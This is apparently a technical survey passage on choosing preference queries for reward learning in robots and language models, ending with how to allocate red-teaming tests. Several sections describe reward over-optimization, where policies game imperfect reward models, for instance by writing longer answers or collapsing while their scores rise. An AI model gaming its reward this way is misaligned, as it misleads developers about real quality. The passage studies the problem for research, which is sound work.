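The most obvious alternative is to choose the questions that reveal the most about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues reject this because it requires a distribution over all possible policies, and because it doesn't matter which of two nearly equal policies is better. Select-LLM used this objective to choose language models, and it sometimes chose poorly when the developer stopped early.

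IDRL doesn't directly measure the value of information either. Suppose one policy leads another by an estimated 10, with a standard deviation of 3, while in a second pair the lead is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The first difference is more uncertain, but learning it exactly is worth only about 0.0003, because the leader is almost certainly better. Learning the second is worth about 0.20. In practice, Thompson sampling would rarely produce the first pair, since the trailing policy is better under only about one in 2,300 sampled rewards. This protection requires drawing new policies as answers come in.

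### How well it worked

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL most clearly on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The robot received 20 ratings of short clips, and the researchers then measured the regret of the policy it learned:

| Selection rule | Swimmer-Corridor | Ant-Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
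| Clips likely to beat the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

At first IDRL chose clips near the start of the corridor, because the candidate policies hadn't learned to go further. As the robot improved, it chose clips further along. The other rules spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL's reward model was not reliably more accurate than the others, and in smaller test environments its average error over all states was usually larger. But IDRL produced the best policies, so a developer who judged the methods by reward-model error would have rejected the best one.

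Two of the smaller tests show why other shortcuts fail. In one, the robot had to choose between two paths and would then wander at random along the one it chose. One path had a reward of 0.8 everywhere, and the other had a higher peak but a lower average. Asking where the reward is highest would focus the questions on the path with the higher peak, which was the worse choice. In the other test, the robot had no control over its movement in the first ten states, so it could learn little about how to act from questions about them.

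The advantage was much smaller in Sadigh and colleagues' driving simulator, where information gain about the reward did almost as well. Maximum regret did worse there than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Lindner and colleagues could not tell why, because the original code was not public and the two setups differed in several ways.

They also built a version of IDRL with a neural-network reward model, similar to Christiano and colleagues' earlier setup, and tested it on eight standard locomotion tasks with 1,400 comparisons of clips. On average it did better than choosing questions at random or by information gain about the reward. It was clearly better on some tasks, about equal on others and worse than random on a few, including HalfCheetah, the only task on which they had tuned its settings. Part of the difference may come from the pool of questions, because IDRL could ask about clips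 from its candidate policies, while the other rules could ask only about clips from the current policy. Without those extra clips, IDRL did better on one task and worse on others.

The method needs fewer questions but much more computing. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the other rules. Training the candidate policies only once cut the time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but regret rose because the robot kept comparing policies that earlier answers had already made implausible. The neural-network version took about 80 hours instead of 20. The method is worth using only if an expert's answers cost more than the extra computing.

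All the answers in these experiments came from a simulated expert whose reward the researchers knew, so the results don't show whether people can answer IDRL's questions reliably. A tired labeler might see almost no difference between a clip that distinguishes two policies in theory and another clip.

### Letting the designer choose which differences matter

A developer may care about something other than the single best policy, such as whether the reward ranks all behaviors correctly. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a function $f(R, R')$ that measures how well two rewards agree. The robot then asks the question that is expected to leave the plausible rewards in closest agreement:

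$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{R,R'\,\mid\,Q,q}\big[f(R,R')\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is over two rewards drawn independently from the robot's beliefs after the answer $q$. Nobody knows the true reward, so the second draw stands in for it. Once all the plausible rewards agree by the designer's measure, further questions have no value. Information gain about the parameters is a special case in which $f$ depends only on the parameters' probability after the answer.

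For the delivery robot, let $f$ be 1 if two values of $w$ lead to the same route and 0 if they don't. Before any questions, two random values lead to the same route 43 percent of the time. Asking whether $w$ is above 0.5 raises this to 71 percent on average, and asking the user to choose between routes A and B raises it to 80 percent. The second question gives 0.015 bits less information about $w$, but it raises agreement more because it divides the values of $w$ where the best route changes.

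| What the rule reduces | First question | Average number of questions until the route is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about $w$ | Is $w$ above 0.5? | 2.5 |
| The costliest confusion | Route A or C? | 2.0 |
| Disagreement about the route | Route A or B? | 1.4 |

(With only one unknown weight, IDRL would start with the same halving question as plain information gain, because learning any difference between routes is the same as learning $w$. Its advantage comes from parameters that cancel, and this example has none.)

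This count treats every wrong route as equally bad. A designer who cares how large the loss is could set $f$ to minus the regret of following one reward's best policy when the other reward is true. The rule would then come close to the value of information, except that it scores the best policy for a randomly drawn reward rather than the policy that is best on average. The robot would again need an optimal policy for every candidate reward, which is the practical problem Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid.

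Their own measures of agreement avoid it. One checks whether two rewards predict the same answers to a chosen set of comparisons, and another whether they assign similar relative probabilities to a chosen set of behaviors. A third, the EPIC distance, compares two rewards after removing differences that cannot change the optimal policy.

The designer can also draw those comparisons or behaviors from a different setting than the questions. Ellis and colleagues tested this in three pairs of settings:

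| Where the robot asked | Where the reward had to work |
|---|---|
| Synthetic behaviors with 15 random features | Behaviors in which 10 of the features were always close to −1 or 1 |
| A simulated Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient | A simulated Jaco arm doing the same |
| Comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions | Comments on a forum about philosophy |

In all three, choosing questions with the second setting in mind produced learned rewards that agreed better with the true reward in that setting than choosing them for information gain about the parameters did. The simulated users answered about 95 percent of questions correctly. Even the Reddit experiment, which used real comments, used random combinations of features such as readability and sentiment as the "true" rewards.

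One result went against the theory. On Reddit, after the first few questions, the rule for predicting answers did better than the rule for relative probabilities, even when the researchers scored both by relative probabilities. They suggest this may be because the questions were chosen one at a time. They also measured agreement between rewards rather than the quality of a policy. The method needs a manageable distribution over the reward's parameters, so they left large neural networks for future work.

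### Labeling recorded behavior

Sometimes a dataset records behavior but not rewards. A company might have millions of recorded robot movements but only enough money for experts to rate a few thousand. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) choose which movements to label, fit a reward model to the labels, use it to fill in the missing rewards, and train a policy on the result.

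For rewards and movements that depend linearly on known features, they prove a bound on how far the learned policy's return $J(\hat\pi)$ falls below that of the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \Gamma + \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}$$

The first term, $\Gamma$, depends on the recorded movements, so no choice of labels can reduce it. In the second, $\sigma(s,a)$ is the reward model's uncertainty about taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\alpha$ sets the width of the confidence interval, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The average is over the situations the best policy would encounter, so uncertainty about other situations doesn't affect the bound.

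The best policy is unknown, so their method, SURE, uses the current policy to estimate which situations matter. It takes the recorded movements with the highest estimated value as temporary targets and calculates how strongly each unlabeled movement leads toward them, possibly over many steps. It then scores each movement by

$$\rho\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

where $\rho$ measures how well the movement leads to the targets, mixed with how common such movements are in the data. A movement with $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.001$ scores 0.0005, while one with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.01$ scores 0.002. SURE would label the second first, even though the model is less uncertain about it.

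Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the distinct recorded states needed labels before the policy reached 95 percent of the return it would have had with every label:

| Selection rule | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| IDRL, adapted to recorded data | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Leads to valuable states | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Most uncertain reward | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
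| Random | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

The adapted IDRL did fairly well in the mazes but badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to its reliance on estimates of each policy's return, which are harder to make from recorded data when the robot has many moving parts. The size of SURE's advantage depends on the target return. To reach 80 percent of the full return on HalfCheetah, SURE needed labels for 0.30 percent of the states, compared with 0.36 percent for random selection.

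SURE is less focused on the decision than IDRL in one respect, because it gives a high score to any uncertain state on the way to a valuable one, even if every good policy passes through it. In the food-gathering example, it could use a label on the cherry. Its advantage on recorded data probably comes from not having to estimate small differences between policies, which may justify an occasional wasted label. The labels in these tests were the simulators' exact rewards, so the results don't cover human comparisons or labels with mistakes.

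### Asking while acting

All of these methods treat asking questions as separate from doing the task. An assistance game combines them. *AssistanceZero* (2025), citing Shah and colleagues (2020) among others, describes it as a game in which a user and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant is initially uncertain about. Asking a question is one of the assistant's possible actions and takes time like any other. The assistant asks when the answer is likely to improve its later actions enough to justify the interruption.

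Suppose a kitchen assistant is 70 percent sure that the user wants pasta rather than rice. Serving the wrong dish means a loss of 10 points, and asking a question means a loss of 1. Guessing has an expected loss of 3, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95 percent sure, the expected loss would be 0.5 and it should cook pasta without asking. If there is no rice in the house, the answer can't change what it cooks, so asking has no value. The assistant can also delay the question by first chopping onions, which both dishes need. In the meantime, the user may take out the pasta and make the question unnecessary.

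This behavior follows from maximizing the shared reward, so it needs no special rule for choosing questions. But the assistant has to plan for every answer it might receive, and its beliefs have to be reasonable. An assistant that is wrongly 95 percent sure of pasta won't ask the question that would correct it. The recent paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the user and assistant interact repeatedly and the assistant learns only from the user's actions. It measures success by how much value the pair loses compared with the best joint policy in hindsight, so learning the user's reward counts only if it makes the assistant act better.

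## Choosing preference data for training language models

Several of the methods for robots require training a policy for every plausible reward, which is rarely practical for a large language model. Developers instead usually collect comparisons to make a reward model more accurate, and assume that a more accurate reward model will lead to a better policy.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested this assumption. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but training depends on those gaps. The usual way to train a policy against a reward model is with policy gradient methods. These make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below, in proportion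 to the difference. If the answers the policy usually writes all have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes.

Reward variance measures this spread for a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose a policy almost always gives one of two answers to a prompt, and one time in a thousand gives a third answer that is better than both. Compare two reward models:

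| | Best answer | Good answer | Bad answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the policy writes it | 0.1% | 49.95% | 49.95% | | |
| Score from the first reward model | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.001 |
| Score from the second reward model | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The first reward model ranks every pair correctly, but it gives nearly the same score to the two answers the policy writes. At the start of training, the second reward model pushes the policy toward the good answer more than a hundred times as strongly. A developer with a small training budget would therefore get a better policy from the second, less accurate reward model. With enough training, the first would produce the better policy because it eventually leads the policy to the best answer.

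Razin and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the training time. The time $t$ that the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy before training and $c$ depends on the size of the increase and on the model. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum by a factor of ten. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. It holds because low variance makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly during training.

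Two further theorems cover a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer. The first shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while another that misranks almost every pair makes it fast. The inaccurate model only needs to score one truly good answer far above the rest. The second shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers one policy writes but similar scores to those another writes.

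For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, whose answers Pythia had written, and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They normalized all the reward models to the same scale, because otherwise scaling up the scores would raise their variance.

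| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on on-policy pairs only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, scores closer together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general law. They note that accuracy and gain can be related differently in other sets of reward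 models. More surprisingly, some of the imperfect reward models initially raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself did.

The middle rows of the table matter most for data collection. A developer who tested reward models on UltraFeedback answers could not have distinguished the mixed training set from the one without on-policy pairs. But training on the mixed set gave much higher variance and better accuracy on the answers the policy would write. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own answers produced poor policies and tended to be exploited.

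Accuracy still matters. In longer training runs, the true reward stopped rising earlier when the policy was trained on an imperfect reward model than when it was trained on the true reward itself, and it could fall. Accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the true reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate.

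For best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. It ranks the best available answer first, so its SPO loss is zero regardless of the distances between scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy across several subjects, likewise found that accuracy on the benchmark was a strong signal of how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling, but was necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. It recommends reusing the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model within one's own setup instead of downloading the finished model.

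### When the score rises and quality falls

Training against an imperfect reward model for too long is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by treating one reward model as the truth and training others on its labels. As a policy trained against one of these other models, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the "true" model rose and then fell. The cause resembles the optimizer's curse, since training searches for high-scoring answers and the imperfect model gives some of them scores that are too high.

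Larger reward models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes for training the same policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score mainly by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter model, answer length was much more stable, and the policy did best on a test of general chat quality. Reward models that scored higher on an accuracy benchmark were generally better, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy.

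*R-Align* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Two language models used as reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on separate tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

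One possible remedy is a better measure of accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some ranking errors do no harm to policy gradient training and some even help, so an accuracy score should not count all errors equally. In tests with three model families, accuracy measures that accounted for harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. A developer choosing between two reward models therefore learns more from a short training run with each than from their benchmark scores, although the runs take more compute.

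### Choosing pairs from many models' answers

If accuracy is an unreliable guide, the developer can judge comparisons by the policy they produce. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine selection rules this way. Thirty public models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small neural networks predicted each answer's quality and how uncertain the prediction was. For each prompt, the selection rule then chose two answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers updated the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

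To see how some of these rules differ, suppose the ensemble predicts these scores for five answers:

| Answer | Predicted score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Strong 1 | 3.0 | ±0.2 |
| Strong 2 | 2.8 | ±0.2 |
| Erratic 1 | 0.5 | ±1.5 |
| Erratic 2 | 0 | ±1.5 |
| Weak | −3.0 | ±0.3 |

- **InfoMax** picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the probability that one answer beats the other. Here it picks the two erratic answers, for which this probability could be anywhere from 8 to 97 percent.
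- **Double Thompson sampling** draws a plausible score for each answer and takes the highest, then repeats the draw to get a different answer. It picks the two strong answers.
- **Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS)** takes the highest answer in one draw and the lowest in another. It picks the weak answer and one of the strong ones, usually the first.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one answer wins. It picks the first strong answer and the weak one.
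- **DeltaQwen** ignores the predictions. It always pairs the answers of two models from the Qwen 3 family, with 32 and 0.6 billion parameters, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It needs no labels.

Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. They tested the policy on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, and the reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored an average of 0.506 on the policy tests and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The last two columns show how the judge rated the chosen pairs on a scale from 1 to 5.

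| Selection rule | Gain in trained policy | Gain in reward model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

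The results for InfoMax and DeltaQwen show that the same data can be good for training a reward model but bad for training a policy, or the reverse. InfoMax produced a reward model about as good as random selection did, but the worst policy in the table, while DeltaQwen produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. A developer who chose between the two datasets by reward-model accuracy would have picked the one that trained the worse policy.

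Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers, but the policy learned little from its pairs. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. When both are excellent, they may differ only in wording, and training can even make a good answer less likely. With InfoMax, the policy learned from preferred answers that were worse than the average answer in randomly chosen pairs, because the ensemble was most uncertain about small, older models, whose answers varied widely in quality.

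DRTS and DeltaUCB are hard to justify as ways of gathering information. When the gap within a pair is more than two and a half points on a five-point scale, the label is usually easy to predict, so its information gain is small. DeltaQwen uses no labels. But a preference pair in DPO is a training example as well as a measurement. These rules choose useful examples, and the label mostly confirms what the ensemble already predicted. A rule that ranks pairs only by the information in their labels ignores their value as training examples.

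The differences between policies were large compared with the noise. Melikidze and colleagues treated a difference of 0.008 in the average policy score as significant. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The average depends heavily on the chat benchmark, where the gains were largest. Without that benchmark, DRTS still gained 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random pairs and 0.077 for DeltaQwen.

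The evidence that the active rules improve reward models is weaker. When the researchers reran DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average gains on the reward-model benchmark fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run of random selection. The policy gains fell less, to 0.114 and 0.101. Some drop was to be expected from the optimizer's curse, because the researchers had chosen the active rules' settings by their benchmark scores. They also tuned these settings separately for policies and reward models, so the two gains in the same table row may come from different datasets.

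The best rule also depended on the training method. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that also train directly on pairs. DRTS led random selection by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO lead was no larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs. InfoMax remained a poor choice. With IPO, its dataset reduced the policy's score in grade-school mathematics from 0.758 to almost zero.

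The rule reduces the number of labels needed but not the computing, since all 30 models still have to answer each prompt before the rule can be applied. A smaller pool can work if its models differ enough in quality. DRTS did nearly as well with the five largest and five smallest models as with all 30, but much worse with only the 15 largest.

### Asking about the current policy's answers

Google DeepMind researchers had much more success with uncertainty. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts. They compared four algorithms:

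1. Offline RLHF collects all comparisons between answers from the starting policy, then trains a reward model, then trains the policy.
2. Periodic RLHF repeats this process after every 25,600 labels, using answers from the latest policy.
3. Online RLHF updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers, and the algorithm picks two at random for labeling.
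4. Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but picks the two answers whose comparison is most uncertain.

To measure this uncertainty, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. Each member $Z$ gives its own probability that answer $Y$ would beat answer $Y'$, and the algorithm chooses the pair on which these probabilities vary most:

$$\max_{Y,Y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_Z\big[\,p(Y \succ Y'\mid X, Z)\,\big]$$

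Like information gain, this measure is zero when every member predicts a 50 percent chance that either answer will be preferred. If half the members predict 90 percent for one answer and half predict 10, the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

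Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that a simulated human rater prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported 2- to 5-fold reductions in labels, on a much narrower range of prompts.

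This tenfold saving comes from two steps. The first, from offline to online RLHF, changes when the algorithm updates the policy and therefore which answers people compare, but the pairs are still random. The second, from online RLHF to information-directed exploration, mainly changes how the algorithm selects the pair. Asghari and colleagues found large gains from both steps, so the selection rule alone doesn't account for the tenfold saving.

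The online algorithms also needed a change to the training method, because earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$ to the training signal, which becomes $p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the answer being trained on beats the other one. Without this correction, a developer would have had to stop early or train more slowly, losing part of the gain.

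The paper is better known for a claim of a thousandfold saving, which is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the win rate after $n$ labels to the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each algorithm. The fitted curves imply that a million labels with the new algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the offline curve would have to keep the same shape over a further factor of 5,000. A small error in $b$ would change the result enormously.

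### Why uncertainty worked in one case and failed in the other

InfoMax and DeepMind's rule are nearly the same, since both use an ensemble to find the pair whose preference probability is least certain. Yet InfoMax trained a worse policy than random selection, and DeepMind's rule trained a better one. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a useful third case because it collected answers from the current policy, as Asghari and colleagues did, but trained directly on the pairs with DPO, as Melikidze and colleagues did.

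| | Melikidze and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the answers | 30 other models | The policy in training | The policy in training |
| What the labels train | The policy, with DPO (separately, a reward model) | A reward model that then trains the policy | The policy, with DPO |
| When the policy changes | Once, after all labeling | After every 64 labels | Throughout labeling |
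| Policy from uncertainty-based selection, compared with random | Worse | Better | No consistent difference |

One likely reason is the pool of answers. When the answers come from 30 models, most of the uncertainty is about the erratic ones, and the policy may never write anything like their answers. When the current policy writes all the answers, every uncertain comparison is between answers it might give. Restricting the pool this way makes a general-purpose rule more relevant to the decision, much as Lindner and colleagues' method for robots left out questions that did not affect the candidate policies. The frequent updates keep the pool relevant as the policy changes.

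The training method probably matters even more. In DPO, the policy trains on the same pairs that the rater labels, so an uncertain pair of mediocre answers is a poor training example even if its label is informative. Asghari and colleagues instead collect labels on uncertain pairs to improve a reward model, which then scores all 16 answers. The policy trains mainly on the highest-scoring answer against the lowest-scoring one, and for some prompts also on the second-highest against the second-lowest. This gives the policy the high-contrast pairs that DRTS and DeltaUCB are designed to find, without extra labels. Only about a quarter of the policy's training pairs are the ones sent to the rater.

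Melikidze and colleagues' reward-model results support this explanation. InfoMax led to a better reward model than random selection on three of the four sets of prompts, although the difference was small on the first. But its DPO policies were worse than those from random selection on all four. Asghari and colleagues also tried to update the policy directly, without a reward model, and none of their attempts performed nearly as well as online RLHF.

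Oh and colleagues' result fits as well, though they used a different rule. It first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy. Across three kinds of task and models with up to 7 billion parameters, this rule gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Answers from a single model tend to be closer in quality than answers from 30 models, so there are fewer large differences to select.

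The rule did help in one case where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless, using a judge specialized in safety, random selection reduced the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average. The standard deviation was 15.9 because only some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. A developer who can't repeat a failed run might want this protection, but the stronger models in the study needed it much less.

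None of the three studies varies these factors one at a time, so the explanation is plausible but not established. The most direct test would be to run InfoMax in DeepMind's setup with answers from 30 other models, and then again with DPO in place of the reward model.

All of these experiments, including Razin and colleagues', used simulated judges. Asghari and colleagues' rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. It chose randomly with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the reward model trained on its choices assumes the same kind of noise. Human raters also get tired, disagree with one another and have trouble comparing two long answers. Such errors would probably hurt a rule that seeks uncertain pairs more than one that picks a strong answer and a weak one.

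A simulated judge is also a weak test of the final policy if it supplied the training labels, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiment. Oh and colleagues found that policies trained with a weak judge beat their starting model more than 90 percent of the time according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Stronger judges led to smaller losses. Still, a reduction in labels is more valuable if tests independent of the training judge show the same improvement.

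### Guarantees on the number of labels

Theoretical work usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in a linear bandit. These features might come from a frozen language model.

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) evaluate a policy by the largest gap, over all prompts, between the true reward of the best answer and that of the answer the learned reward model ranks first. They show that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, 9,999 of 10,000 prompts give information about only one of two features, and the remaining prompt also depends on the other. With 100 labels on randomly chosen prompts, there is at least a 98 percent chance that the developer never sees the remaining prompt and that every label favors the better answer. The reward model then gets the remaining prompt wrong, which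 loses about 9.2 units of reward.

How much this failure matters depends on the developer's goal. The average loss over all prompts is only 0.0009, so the random sample was good enough for general quality. But if the rare prompt is a request for help with a weapon, the developer may care only about the worst case.

Their algorithm, APO, always asks about the prompt and pair of answers with the most uncertain difference in reward:

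$$\max_{x,a,a'}\;\big\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')\big\|_{H^{-1}}$$

where $\phi$ gives an answer's features and $H$ summarizes the information collected so far. Das and colleagues prove that the largest gap then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels, ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. The selection rule aims at an accurate estimate, but the guarantee is about a decision, because accurate estimates limit regret.

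In tests, policies trained on pairs chosen by APO won 60 percent of comparisons against policies trained on randomly chosen pairs. Both models were small, one being GPT-2 and the other a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. For the Gemma test, the researchers built a training set in which over half the pairs were close to a tie, which they expected to favor careful selection.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* sets a different goal, which is to rank every pair in the dataset correctly. It objects to rules like APO's because they look only at how wide a confidence interval is and not at where it lies. Suppose one answer leads by an estimated 2.0, with an interval of ±1, and in another pair the lead is 0.2, with an interval of ±0.5. APO would ask about the first pair, although its winner is already clear. The paper's greedy rule instead asks about the pair with the largest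 value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|$$

where $z$ is the difference in features between the two answers, $\hat\theta$ contains the estimated weights, and $D(z)$ is half the width of the interval. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the rule asks about the second.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a true lead of 1 except one, whose lead is only $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width alone needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to rank them all correctly, because it keeps collecting labels for every pair until the hardest one is settled. The greedy rule needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest lead of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200. The paper also bounds the number of labels needed by a related method that plans its questions in rounds. This bound depends on how close the pairs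 in a particular dataset are, and its main term is within a constant factor of the fewest labels any reliable method could use, provided the true leads are not too large.

But half of those 200 labels go to one pair, where a wrong choice would lose only 0.1. A developer who could tolerate that loss could stop after about 100 labels. The paper defends its stricter goal by pointing out that a reward model can pick the best of three answers and still rank the other two in the wrong order. This mistake doesn't affect best-of-N sampling if the best answer is available, but it does affect policy training, which uses the scores of all the answers.

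The paper tests the greedy rule on best-of-8 sampling with real preference data. At all three labeling budgets, the rule led to better choices than five other rules, including random selection and APO, according to two separate reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. The paper does not establish how a better reward model affects the language model trained on it. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that a guarantee about ranking won't answer this question, because a reward model can rank every pair in a fixed dataset correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the answers that a particular policy generates.

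## Red-teaming to find failures, to estimate their rate or to decide on release

Models still give some harmful answers after preference training, and developers use red-teaming to find them. A developer may want to fix these failures, estimate how often they will happen in use, or make a particular decision, such as whether to release the model. These goals call for different test prompts, and results collected for one goal can be badly misleading for another.

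### One thousand tests for three goals

Suppose a developer sorts the requests it expects into three kinds and roughly guesses how often the model fails on each. It can run 1,000 tests. It is also considering a filter that would block all requests for sensitive advice. The filter is worth the inconvenience to users only if the model fails on more than 2 percent of those requests.

| Kind of request | Share of use | Failure rate | Tests to find failures | Tests in proportion to use | Tests to decide on the filter |
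|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 95% | 0.01% | 0 | 950 | 0 |
| Sensitive advice | 4.9% | 1% | 0 | 49 | 1,000 |
| Attempted misuse | 0.1% | 30% | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected failures | | | 300 | 0.9 | 10 |

A developer looking for failures to repair should test only attempted misuse, because it produces the most failures per test. Thirty percent of those tests would fail, about 340 times the 0.09 percent failure rate in use. To decide about the filter, the developer needs only the failure rate on sensitive advice, because no result for the other two kinds could change the decision.

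Testing each kind of use in proportion to its frequency gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. But the developer should expect fewer than one failure on average, and the standard error is about as large as the rate. If the developer knows each kind's share of use, it can instead run 640, 330 and 30 tests and weight each kind's failure rate by its share. This halves the standard error, which would take about four times as many tests with proportional testing.

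The weighting works only because the developer knows the shares. When a red team refines a prompt until it succeeds, nobody knows how often users would send that prompt, so no weighting can turn the red team's success rate into a failure rate for ordinary use.

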